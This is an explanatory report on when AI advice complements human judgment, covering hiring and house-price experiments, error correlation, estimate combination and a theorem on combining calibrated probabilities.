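| E | good | bad | good |

Someone who knew only the role should hire everyone for Engineering and Sales and nobody for Communications, and would be right 76% of the time. The best rule that uses only the type is also right 76% of the time. McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions:

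- **Control** participants received no recommendations.
- **Predictive** recommended hiring a type if at least half of its applicants were good. This is the most accurate rule the algorithm could follow alone, and it rejects only type A.
- **Complementary** applied the same test to the Sales and Communications applicants only, on the assumption that people would hire the engineers whatever the algorithm recommended. It rejects types A and E.
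- **Triage** gave the Predictive advice for types A, D and E but sent no recommendation for B and C, where the participant's knowledge of the role settles the matter.
- **Complementary Triage** gave the Complementary advice for A, D and E and also sent nothing for B and C.

The second column of the table below shows the share of decisions that would be right if people followed every recommendation. It applies only to rules that always send a recommendation. The ceiling is the score an ideal decision-maker would get if they knew the role, the recommendation and the pool. Both follow from the pool above.

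| Condition | Right if always followed | Ceiling | Participants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 76% | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76% | 84% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 72% | 92% | 81.6% |
| Triage | – | 92% | 78.8% |
| Complementary Triage | – | 96% | 80.1% |

The Complementary algorithm is less accurate than the Predictive one, but people did better with it by more than five percentage points. The two algorithms differ only on type E applicants. The Predictive algorithm recommends hiring them because three of the five are good. However, two of those three are engineers, and participants already know that engineers are good. The two bad applicants are in Sales, and participants would be inclined to hire them. The Complementary algorithm's advice to reject type E corrects those two mistakes. It is wrong about the engineers, but this does little harm if participants override it.

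Participants usually overrode the algorithm for engineers. They departed from 25.6% of the Complementary recommendations and 19.7% of the Predictive ones, so they followed the more useful advice less often. A company that chose between the two algorithms by how often managers agreed with them would have picked the less useful one.

With the Predictive rule, participants only matched the 76% that either the human or the AI could achieve alone. With the other three rules, they did significantly better than that, which is complementary performance.

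Complementary Triage has the highest ceiling, four points above the simpler Complementary rule, yet participants did at least as well with the simpler rule. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, but the higher ceiling brought no visible benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute this to noisy decisions and to the complexity of the triage rule. People in the control group tended to hire applicants for each role at about the rate at which those applicants were good. For example, 60% of Sales applicants are good, but someone who hires 60% of them at random is right only 52% of the time, whereas someone who hires them all is right 60% of the time. A person who hired at random in this way for every role would score about 71%, close to the control group's 69.5%. The triage rules leave people to make such decisions for types B and C, while the Complementary rule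 gives them a recommendation that is right for most of these applicants.

The differences between conditions also depended on whether participants understood their algorithm. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked. The differences were larger among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly insignificant among those who didn't.

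The experiment is good evidence that the most accurate advice need not be the most helpful, because it randomised the advice and measured real people's decisions. It is weaker evidence about how much a company could gain. McLaughlin and Spiess designed the pool so that participants were certain about engineers and unsure about everyone else. They also knew exactly what the participants could see, whereas the designer of a real hiring tool doesn't know what a manager learns in an interview.

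For that situation, they propose learning from mistakes. The designer collects past decisions that people made without advice, along with the true outcomes, and looks for kinds of cases where people were wrong so often that the opposite decision would have been better. The algorithm recommends the opposite decision in those cases and makes no recommendation in others. This is safe if people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right, and if their own decisions don't get worse when the algorithm is introduced.

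The control group's decisions on type E show why assumptions about compliance matter. In that group, 53% of the type E applicants who were rejected were good, and 36% of those who were hired were bad. If the designer assumes that people are equally likely to comply whether they are right or wrong, the method recommends hiring type E, as the Predictive algorithm did. It switches to the more useful advice to reject them only if the designer assumes that people are about four times as likely to comply when they are wrong as when they are right. The designer can't check this assumption using records of unaided decisions, and would have to try out some recommendations and see how people respond.

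### Pointing out what a person overlooked

A yes-or-no recommendation does little to help the user decide when to override it. Guo and colleagues' language model, COMPLLLM, instead reads a text and lists the findings that an existing recommendation missed. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they first trained to imitate lists of useful findings and then rewarded for complementary value.

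To test whether the method could identify missing information, the researchers built a medical task in which they knew what was missing. One model determined the "diagnosis" from all the labelled findings in a radiology report, and another made recommendations without using two of them, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. COMPLLLM's task was to name the missing findings from the reports. It scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 means finding all of them with no false alarms. The same base model scored 0.42 with ordinary instructions and no extra training.

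In the experiment most relevant to accuracy, 232 people judged whether conversations between humans and language models were toxic. The correct answer was the majority vote of a large, varied group of annotators. Participants always saw the conversation and the verdict of one demographic group, which served as the existing recommendation. In one condition, they saw nothing else. In the other three, they also saw findings from COMPLLLM, findings from a method that ignores the existing recommendation, or the direct prediction of a model trained to give the correct answer.

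The direct predictions had the highest theoretical value of any of these aids, but people who saw them were right only 48.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% for those who saw nothing extra. The findings that didn't account for the existing recommendation didn't help either, as people who saw them were right 48.0% of the time. People who saw COMPLLLM's findings were right 60.9% of the time.

COMPLLLM's findings all came from a conversation that was already on the screen, so an ideal decision-maker would have gained nothing from them. Their complementary value, measured against everything on the screen, would therefore have been zero, even though the aid raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points. The improvement must have come from drawing people's attention to evidence they had overlooked or hadn't known how to weigh, whereas the roof model in the house example supplies a fact the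 person can't see.

The result comes from one task, and participants scored near 50%, about what guessing would give, so they may have found the question unusually confusing. The study also doesn't show why they used the direct predictions so little. Two doctors who reviewed COMPLLLM's findings on six heart cases mostly agreed with them, but one spotted a relevant history of heart problems that the model had missed. In the paper-reviewing test, the findings raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9%, even though Gemini already had the human reviews that the findings came from.

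### When accuracy does settle the matter

If an AI's evidence already contains everything the person knows, and the AI makes the best use of it, then its accuracy shows how useful it can be. Once an ideal decision-maker has seen the AI's estimate, the person's decision D tells them nothing more. The best payoff with both is then just R(V), the best payoff with the AI's output alone, and its complementary value is

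R(V) − R(D).

R(D) is the same whichever AI the person uses, so the AI with the highest standalone value also adds the most. In the house example, a model that reports a + b + c is both more accurate and more useful to the person than one that reports a + b. But an ideal decision-maker who had such an AI would ignore the person, so accuracy is a perfect guide to usefulness only when the person has no information to contribute.

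McLaughlin and Spiess reach a similar condition by considering people's behaviour. If people follow every recommendation and have no private information, the best recommendation is the algorithm's most accurate decision. Their participants had private information and did not follow every recommendation.

Between these extremes, accuracy can still be a reasonable guide when the models draw on similar evidence. Amin and colleagues consider a person and an AI who each combine many small pieces of evidence from a common pool. When the overlap (the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has) is fixed, a more capable AI always adds more for someone who uses it optimally. But if people keep misusing its advice, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than the two do together.

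They also argue that the overlap should stay roughly constant across generations of models that learn from the same sources, because they assume that a better model picks up additional evidence at random from what is available. Training towards a benchmark might instead favour evidence that experts already use, and a new kind of input, such as a different sensor, would also change the overlap. A hospital that replaces an X-ray model with a more accurate successor can therefore rely on accuracy with some confidence. If it is choosing between an X-ray model and one that uses blood tests, it needs to know what its radiologists are missing.

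## Do the errors have to be uncorrelated?

An AI can supply human-complementary information even if its errors are correlated with the person's, and uncorrelated errors don't guarantee that it will. Error correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how strongly the two sets of errors move together across cases. A low or negative correlation often helps a team, especially when nobody is sure how good the AI is.

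### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients, and each gets 80 right. A perfect chooser picks the right answer whenever at least one of them gives it. If the doctor and the AI fail on the same 20 patients, the perfect chooser also gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, the AI fails on a fifth of the 20 patients the doctor gets wrong, so both fail on 4 patients and the perfect chooser gets 96 right. If they never fail on the same patient, it gets all 100 right.

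A chooser with no idea who is right averages 80 correct in every case. With independent errors, for example, both are right on 64 patients and exactly one is right on 32. Tossing a coin for those 32 gets 16 right on average, for a total of 80.

How often two judges agree is a poor guide to how many mistakes they share, because accurate judges agree often anyway. Two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time are both right or both wrong in 90.5% of cases, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

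kappa = (observed rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate).

The observed rate is how often the judges are both right or both wrong. The expected rate is how often this would happen if their accuracies were unchanged but their errors were independent. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, the expected rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

| Shared mistakes | Both right or both wrong | Kappa | Perfect chooser |
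|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 | 96 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 | 100 |

A perfect chooser improves on the better of two judges only in cases where the weaker judge alone is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, counted these cases on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, answering by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect chooser would have been right on 78.0%. If the people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, it would have been right on 87%.

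Shi and colleagues also tested real choosers, automatic rules that picked between the person's answer and the model's mainly by how confident each was. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule in each one averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

Nearly independent errors don't guarantee a much larger gain. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of specially trained language models with the majority vote of experts on 89 management research pitches. The models and the experts were both wrong on 20 pitches, and about 19 would be expected if their errors were independent. But the experts were right on only 37 pitches, which limited what they could add. The models got just 13 of those wrong, so someone who always chose correctly between the two would have gained 14.6 points over the models, only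 slightly more than the 12.7 points in Shi and colleagues' data.

### Combining two estimates

With numerical estimates, a team can blend two answers instead of choosing between them. Suppose the person's and the AI's estimates are both unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The person's errors have a standard deviation, or spread, of s, the AI's have a spread of t, and the error correlation is r. If the person's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

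w²s² + (1 − w)²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the person's estimate:

w = (t² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst).

Substituting this back gives the smallest variance that a weighted average can achieve:

s²t²(1 − r²) / (s² + t² − 2rst).

Physicists use the same formula to combine measurements from different experiments, as *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) explains. The table below applies it to three cases. In each, the person's estimate alone has a variance of 1.

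| Person's spread | AI's spread | Error correlation | Best weight on the AI | Variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −1/3 | 0.8 |

Combining two equally good estimates improves on either one even when their errors are fairly strongly correlated, for example at 0.5. If the spread of the AI's errors doubles and the correlation stays the same, the AI's estimate adds nothing to the human's. If the correlation then rises to 0.8, the AI's estimate becomes useful again, but only with a negative weight.

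This happens because the gap between the two estimates can contain information about the person's error. With spreads of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the AI's error is 1.6 times the person's error plus independent noise. If the AI's estimate is higher than the person's, the person's estimate is probably also too high, and they should move away from the AI's estimate. For example, if the person says 100 and the AI says 106, the best combination is 98. With a correlation of 0.5, the AI's error equals the person's error plus independent noise, so the gap is only noise and contains no information about the person's error.

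The AI's best weight is zero when r = s/t and negative when r is higher. With spreads of 1 and 2, the variance is 0.8 whether the errors are uncorrelated or have a correlation of 0.8. A perfect correlation would reduce the variance to zero, because the AI's error would always be twice the person's, and anyone who knew this could work out the truth from the two estimates.

But using a negative weight is risky. Lista warns that the result then depends strongly on the correlation, which has to be known accurately. If someone uses the best weights for a correlation of 0.8 but the true correlation is 0.5, the variance is 1.33, which is worse than ignoring the AI. If the errors are uncorrelated, the same weights give a variance of 2.22.

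Forecasters have the same problem. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) cites a result by Radchenko and colleagues that some of the best weights are likely to be negative when forecasts are highly correlated. But Wang and colleagues note that estimates of the correlations can be unstable in this situation. Some of the methods that Bates and Granger proposed in 1969 treat the errors as uncorrelated. Others rule out negative weights. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) explains that this prevents a forecaster from subtracting one estimate from another, but also from canceling shared errors.

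### When errors come from missing information

The combination formula is also limited because it requires the weights to add up to 1. In the house example, suppose again that the person reports a + b and the AI reports a + c. Their errors are c and b, which are uncorrelated and have equal spreads, so the formula gives each report a weight of 1/2 and leaves a variance of 1/2, whereas weights of 2/3 each would leave a variance of only 1/3.

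The better rule also uses the town's average price. Written in actual prices rather than differences from the average, it is

2/3 × person's estimate + 2/3 × AI's estimate − 1/3 × average price.

The weights add up to 1 again. The average price acts as a third, worse estimate whose errors are correlated with those of the other two. It gets a negative weight for the same reason the AI did at a correlation of 0.8.

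The house example follows the framework in *Partial Information Framework* (2015), where forecasters differ only because they use different information. The errors of two measuring instruments, by contrast, are noise added to the truth. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) treats pooling all the forecasters' information as the theoretical optimum, but notes that in practice only the forecasts are available.

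### Correlation and complementary value

Zero error correlation isn't enough to make an AI useful. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill, and an AI calls every patient healthy. It is right about 80 of them. A doctor is right about 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones, so they make 4 mistakes among the ill and 16 among the healthy. The doctor and the AI share 4 mistakes, the number expected if their errors were independent. A perfect chooser between their answers would be right about 96 patients, but only because it already knows who is ill. The AI's output is the same for every patient, so its complementary value is zero.

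A constant guess can do the same with numbers. When a person reads lengths off a tape measure, their errors may be unrelated to the true length. If an AI always answers "10 metres", its error depends only on the true length, so in that case the two errors are uncorrelated.

Zero correlation isn't necessary either, as the combinations with correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 showed. Correlation also doesn't measure the amount of complementary information. The table below shows five reports that an AI could give to the person who estimates a + b. The complementary values assume that a, b and c follow bell curves.

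| AI's report | Error correlation | Complementary value |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 0 |
| a + c | 0 | 2/3 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| half of c | 0.33 | 1 |
| twice c | −0.58 | 1 |

The reports a + c and c both have errors uncorrelated with the person's, but c is worth more. The last three reports contain identical information, since anyone who knows the scale can convert one into another. Halving or doubling the report changes the error correlation but not what an ideal decision-maker can learn from it.

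A better measure starts from what the person's own estimate can't predict about the AI's report. Byun and Wilder call this the AI residual. If the person reports a + b, the best prediction of a + c is half of the person's report, so the residual is

(a + c) − (a + b)/2 = a/2 − b/2 + c.

When loss is squared error and the variables follow bell curves, the complementary value is the squared covariance between the residual and the person's error, divided by the variance of the residual. For two quantities that each average zero, covariance is the average of their product. Here the covariance is 1 and the residual's variance is 1.5, so the value is 1²/1.5 = 2/3. Doubling the report would quadruple both the squared covariance and the variance, so the value would stay the same.

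Byun and Wilder also prove an identity that shows how error correlation enters into this. By "error" they mean the noise in a report, which is the part that the true value doesn't account for. In their model, the covariance between the AI's report and the person's error equals

(covariance of the AI's report with the truth) × q − (covariance of the two noises),

where q is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise. An AI's report therefore predicts the person's error better if it follows the truth more closely, if the person's estimates are noisier, or if the two noises have less in common. Error correlation affects only the last term.

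Their definition gives a different correlation from the usual one. In the house example, the ordinary errors of a + b and a + c are uncorrelated, but the noises have a correlation of −0.5. Among houses with the same price, a house with an unusually large b must have a smaller a or c. So when the person's report is high for a house of that price, the AI's tends to be low.

### A second person or a machine

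Error correlation is more directly useful for deciding whom to add to a team. Suppose one radiologist reads each scan and a hospital can afford a second reader, either another radiologist or a machine. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a human-machine pair is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Complementary performance instead compares the team with each member alone.

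They model a task in which a person or a machine assigns one of several labels to an image:

1. Each judge has a hidden score for every label, and the correct label tends to score higher.
2. The two judges' scores for the same label may be correlated.
3. The person names one label and rates their confidence as low, medium or high. The machine gives a probability for every label.
4. Images with known labels reveal how the answers and confidence relate to the truth. The model then uses both judges' responses to infer the most likely label for a new image.

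Let h and m be the abilities of the person and the machine, meaning how far the correct label stands out relative to the spread of the scores. If both have scores with the same spread, the accuracy of each pair rises with one number:

- For two people, it is h√(2 / (1 + r₁)), where r₁ is the correlation between people.
- For two machines, it is m√(2 / (1 + r₂)), where r₂ is the correlation between machines.
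- For a mixed pair, it is √((h² + m² − 2rhm) / (1 − r²)), where r is the correlation between the person and the machine.

The mixed pair is the best choice if its number is larger than the other two. When the person and the machine are equally able, the mixed pair's number simplifies to h√(2 / (1 + r)). The mixed pair is then the best choice exactly when r is lower than both r₁ and r₂.

The square of the mixed pair's number is one divided by the smallest variance from the combination formula, with each judge's ability in place of one over their spread. A higher correlation can therefore help here too. Steyvers and colleagues show that raising r lowers the mixed pair's accuracy only while r is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger one's.

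They tested the model on 1,200 photographs, each distorted at four levels of noise. The data included 28,997 classifications by 145 people and the outputs of five image-recognition networks. The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairing a person with a network generally worked well, but adding AlexNet, the weakest network, didn't always help a person more than adding a second person did.

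To predict when mixed pairs would win, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of machines. With these values, the formulas imply that a mixed pair is best if the machine's ability is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the person and the machine were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4 times. Even then, a much worse judge would add less than a second judge of the better kind.

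The experiment also shows how much a combiner gains from evidence about which judge is right. On the noisiest images, the mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the labels they chose. Adding both judges' confidence and correcting for the labels that each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. The networks are old, and the model treats all participants as equally able, so the estimated correlations are weak evidence about current systems. The formulas still apply to any pair of judges that fits the assumptions.

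### When the AI's quality is uncertain

Steyvers and colleagues could estimate the correlations because they knew the correct labels. The person in Byun and Wilder's model seldom learns the true outcomes, so they don't know how closely the AI's reports follow the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a rule for using the reports that never does worse than ignoring them, whichever of the possible AIs the person has, and sometimes does better.

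The house example can show how this works. Suppose the AI reports

a + kc + noise,

where k is between 0 and 1, and the variance of the noise is 1 − k². If k = 1, the report is a + c. If k = 0, it is a plus pure noise, which has no complementary value for this person. As before, the person can't tell these AIs apart without seeing true prices.

A person who knew k would add 2k/3 of the AI's residual to their own estimate. This would reduce their squared error by 2k²/3, so any k above zero would help, however correlated the errors are.

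If the person knows only that k is at least 1/2, they can safely add a third of the residual. Their squared error falls from 1 to 5/6 if k is 1/2, and to 1/2 if k is 1. If k were 0, adding the same amount would raise their error to 7/6. A person who can't rule out k = 0 therefore can't safely add any positive amount of the residual.

Error correlation provides one way to rule out the harmful cases. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe and useful rule exists if two conditions hold for every AI the person considers possible:

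- The AI's reports have a positive covariance with the truth of at least some fixed amount.
- The AI's noise and the person's noise have a correlation of zero or less.

In the house example, the second condition holds exactly when k is at least 1/2.

If the noises may be positively correlated, the requirement is stricter. Let D be the lowest covariance with the truth that the person considers possible, and G the highest covariance between the two noises. The person can safely give the AI's report a positive weight if and only if

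G < D × q,

where q is again the share of noise in the person's estimates. More shared noise therefore has to be offset by a better AI or a less reliable person. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move towards automation, because the AI is then useful mainly to people whose own estimates are weak.

In the house example, q is 1/3. If the person knows that k is at least 0.2, then D is 1.2 and G is 0.2. That makes D × q equal to 0.4, so the condition holds, even though the noises may be positively correlated. But the person can count on a gain of only about 0.03, compared with 1/6 when k is at least 1/2. If k could be 0, then D × q and G are both 1/3, and the condition fails.

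If each report is the truth plus noise, the condition becomes r < s/t, where s and t are the spreads of the person's and the AI's noise. When the correlation r is above s/t, the AI's weight in the combination formula is negative. A person who knows this can still benefit by using the negative weight, but without knowing whether r is above or below s/t, they can't tell whether to move towards the AI's report or away from it.

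In a simulation, Byun and Wilder set the correlation at 0.8 and the spread of the AI's noise at 1.5. Their cautious rule gave clear gains only when the person's noise was greater than the AI's. They also found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on both real forecasting benchmarks they examined.

The condition of non-positive correlation is less helpful than it looks, because a person can't check it without true outcomes. In the model, everything is fixed except how closely the AI's reports follow the truth, and this also determines the correlation between the noises. Assuming that the noises aren't positively correlated is therefore the same as assuming that the AI is good enough. In the house example, both assumptions mean that k is at least 1/2. The assumption may be reasonable if the AI and the person use different kinds of evidence, but someone still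 has to justify it.

Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay for an experiment that succeeds only if some quantity exceeds a threshold. A positive residual raises the best estimate of the quantity but doesn't always make success more likely, because the AI's report also reduces the uncertainty around the estimate, which makes very high values less likely. Their rule therefore overrules the person only if a worst-case calculation supports it. They also show that for squared error the result holds without bell curves, as long as the AI's reports rise with the truth at some minimum rate and its noise is on average no higher when the person's noise is higher.

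### Combining probabilities without any records

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers a team that knows even less about how its members' judgements relate. Each member gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or by following the more confident member.

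Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate member, whatever the cases are like. This is a much lower standard than complementary performance. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except possibly when another member is completely certain. Any other rule will do worse than every member of the team in some situations.

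Their proof constructs such situations. For example, suppose a doctor and an AI assess 100 patients in two groups of 50, each with 15 ill patients and 35 healthy ones.

In the first group, the doctor can't distinguish the ill patients from 10 of the healthy ones, so they give all 25 of these patients a 60% chance of being ill and the other 25 a 0% chance. The AI can rule out the 10 patients who confuse the doctor, but it can't distinguish the ill patients from the other 25 healthy ones, so it gives these 40 patients a 37.5% chance of being ill. In the second group, the doctor and the AI swap roles.

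Suppose the doctor and the AI each call a patient ill if they put the chance above 50%. The doctor makes 10 mistakes in the first group and 15 in the second, while the AI makes 15 in the first and 10 in the second, so each classifies 75 of the 100 patients correctly. But every ill patient gets 60% from one of them and 37.5% from the other, for an average of 48.75%. Averaging therefore misses all 30 ill patients and classifies only 70 patients correctly. Following the more confident member gives the same result, because 37.5% is further from 50% than 60% is.

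In this example, the doctor and the AI never make a mistake about the same patient, so their errors are negatively correlated. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would be right about every patient. But two sensible rules do worse than either member alone, because each member's probabilities are calibrated only when taken separately. When one member gives a patient a 60% chance of being ill and the other gives 37.5%, the patient is always ill.

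The exception for certainty allows a limited kind of teamwork. A calibrated member who says 0% or 100% is always right, so they can safely overrule the others. Peng and colleagues compare this to sports in which a machine makes the line calls. In the example, following the doctor except when the AI says 0% would correct 10 of the doctor's mistakes and raise the total to 85. Being 95% sure isn't enough for a guarantee, because the member might be wrong in exactly the cases where they disagree with the others.

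The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also applies only when performance is measured by the number of correct decisions. If the team instead reports a probability and is scored by squared error, the average is never worse than the worse member.

Peng and colleagues identify two things that allow teams to do better, one of which is independent errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But people and AI systems often share evidence. Someone who wrongly assumes independence counts that evidence twice, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

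The other is data on how the members' judgements relate to the outcomes. Records of past patients like those in the example would show that whenever both the doctor and the AI gave a patient a chance of illness above zero, the patient was ill. A team that used this pattern would diagnose all 100 patients correctly.

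## Can withholding features create or remove complementary information?

A team with good records can learn how to combine two judgements that share evidence. Without such records, a designer can instead try to keep the shared evidence out of the AI's inputs. Withholding a feature means training and running a model without an input it could have had. This can raise the AI's complementary value if the person already has the feature, but it usually removes what made the AI useful if the person lacks it.

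### Three versions of one model

In the house example, an AI that sees a and c and reports a + c has a complementary value of 2/3 for the person who reports a + b. If the designer withholds c, the AI can report only a, which the person has already counted, so its complementary value falls to 0. If the designer withholds a instead, the AI reports c, and its complementary value rises to 1.

Withholding feature a doubles the model's squared error from 1 to 2, which makes the model worse by the usual standard. Withholding feature c increases the error by the same amount, so the perfect assistant and the useless one score the same in a test on past sales.

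A complementary value of 1 is what an ideal decision-maker would gain, but real people tend to use simpler rules. Some might add the AI's number to their own as if all of it were new. If the AI's estimate is a + c, they get 2a + b + c, which supplies the missing c but counts a twice. Their squared error is 1, the same as without the AI. If the estimate is c, they get the price exactly right. If it is a, they get 2a + b, and their squared error rises to 2. Others might average the AI's estimate with their own. The table shows the squared error for each approach.

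| AI's report | AI alone | Best use of both estimates | Person adds | Person averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + c (nothing withheld) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| c (a withheld) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| a (c withheld) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5/4 |

Someone who averages their estimate with the AI's does better if the AI keeps a. As an estimate of the whole price, c leaves out size and age, so moving halfway towards it loses half of what the person knew about both. The same is true of any weighted average. If the AI's estimate has weight w and the person's has weight 1 − w, the squared error is w² + (1 − w)² when the AI's estimate is a + c, and 2w² + (1 − w)² when it is c.

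How the AI presents its output therefore matters as much as which features it has. People may add an adjustment, such as "The roof takes $10,000 off the price", to their own estimate, but average a full price, such as "This house is worth $290,000", with it. A designer who withholds a feature but still shows a price may make people's estimates worse.

### When the person can subtract

A person who knows how the AI reached its number can remove the overlap themselves. If they subtract a from a + c and add the remaining c to their own estimate, their error is 0, just as it would be if the model had not used a. Withholding a shared feature from this AI therefore helps only people who combine summary estimates or count the shared part twice.

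Subtraction works only if the output is detailed enough. If the AI reports only whether its estimate is above or below the average price, a person looking at a very large house learns little about the roof, because a + c will almost certainly be above average. When the features follow bell curves, this report reduces the squared error of someone who knows a and b by 0.48 on average. If the designer withholds a and the AI reports whether c is above or below average, the reduction is 0.64. Withholding a shared feature can therefore help even a perfectly rational person when the output is yes-or-no.

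The person also has to know how much of the AI's number comes from a. A designer could show them the model's inner workings, but this may not help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who saw a clear model with few features predicted its outputs better than people who saw a black box, but were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. This result is a reason to doubt that many people would subtract a shared feature. Subtracting a feature is a different task from spotting a mistake, but both require people to work with the parts of a prediction and not just the total.

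### Two equally accurate house-price models

Guo and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether complementary value can identify the more helpful of two equally accurate models. They recruited 421 people in the United States, who each valued 12 houses from a set of 733 in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house. Four were readable: the year it was built, its living area, the number of cars its garage could hold and the number of fireplaces. The other two were disguised as "Feature X" (year of remodelling) and "Feature Y" (materials and finish).

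Participants first valued all 12 houses alone. They then saw an AI's prediction for each house and could revise their guess. They earned $3 plus a bonus that started at $3 and shrank as their squared error grew.

Each participant worked with one of two AI models. One used all six features, while the other used only the four readable ones. The six-feature model would have been more accurate with clean inputs, so the researchers added noise to them to match the other model's accuracy.

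| | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| R squared (share of price variance explained) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average percentage error | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| Complementary value, in squared dollars | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁸ |

The four-feature model had 43% less complementary value than the six-feature model, whereas withholding c in the house example reduced the value to zero. One reason for the difference is that real people misjudge the features they can see. Suppose the person in the house example gives size half the weight it deserves and reports a/2 + b. The best prediction from that report alone leaves a squared error of 1.2. An AI that sees only the same two features and reports a + b reduces the error to 1, so it has a complementary value of 0.2. The participants in Ames had no training in valuing houses, while the model had learned from actual sales.

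Another likely reason is that some features can be partly predicted from others. The year a house was built gives some indication of when its owners might have remodelled it, and larger houses may have better finishes. A model without Features X and Y can therefore recover part of the information in them from the features it still has.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding features, because only the six-feature model had noise in its inputs. The noise made its predictions less informative, including about the two features that people couldn't read. Withholding those features from a noise-free model would probably have removed more than 43% of the complementary value. The design still achieved its main purpose of varying complementary value while keeping accuracy nearly constant.

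### An explanation based on complementary value

Guo and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could help people find what the AI added. The usual explanation method, SHAP, starts from a model's average prediction and reveals the features of a case one at a time. It records how far each feature moves the prediction and averages the results over all possible orders, as the Shapley value does.

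In one of the experiment's example screens, the six-feature model valued a house at $286,100. The SHAP table showed that Feature Y added $31,700 to the prediction and Feature X added $7,000. A participant could have added $38,700 to their own first guess to account for these two features, which they couldn't read. This is an easier version of the subtraction in the house example, because the table already lists each feature's contribution. The result would be only approximately right, since a guess based on the readable features may already reflect some of the information in X and Y.

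The new method, ILIV-SHAP, also reveals the features one at a time, but it tracks expected payoff instead of the prediction. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Take all the cases in which the model gave the same prediction as in the present one, along with people's unaided decisions in those cases.
2. Work out what the model would predict if it knew only some of the present case's features.
3. Calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do, over the cases from step 1, if they had the person's decision and this partial prediction.
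4. Score each feature by how much the payoff rises when the partial prediction starts to include it, averaged over all the orders.

Participants in the ILIV-SHAP condition saw the ordinary SHAP figures, but with the features ranked by ILIV-SHAP score. The table highlighted any feature whose score was worth at least 25 cents of bonus. A note explained that the highlights marked features from which the model got a significant amount of human-complementary information.

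The house example suggests that this note was too simple. Suppose that a and c are both 1, so the AI reports 2. An ideal decision-maker gives the person's estimate and the AI's report a weight of 2/3 each. If the decision-maker receives a partial prediction p instead of 2, their squared error rises by (4/9)(2 − p)². With neither feature, p is 0 and the increase is 16/9. With either feature alone, p is 1 and the increase is 4/9. With both, there is no increase. Whichever feature is added first reduces the error by 12/9 and the other reduces it by 4/9, so each gets an average score of 8/9.

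The person already knows a, yet it scores as highly as c. In this example, the method shows how much each feature contributes to an informative prediction, but not which features are new to the person. To show that, a table would have to compare each feature with what the person already knows, as well as with the final prediction.

### What the experiment found

The table below shows how many percentage points the AI took off participants' average percentage error.

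| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| ILIV-SHAP with SHAP | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All conditions | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Guo and colleagues interpret the overall figures of 6.24 and 5.96 as consistent with the models' complementary values. But the difference is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple comparisons). With no explanation or with ordinary SHAP, the model with less complementary value did slightly better, although the margins of error overlap. The six-feature model's overall lead comes entirely from the ILIV-SHAP condition. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model with higher complementary value helps people more when they see only its predictions.

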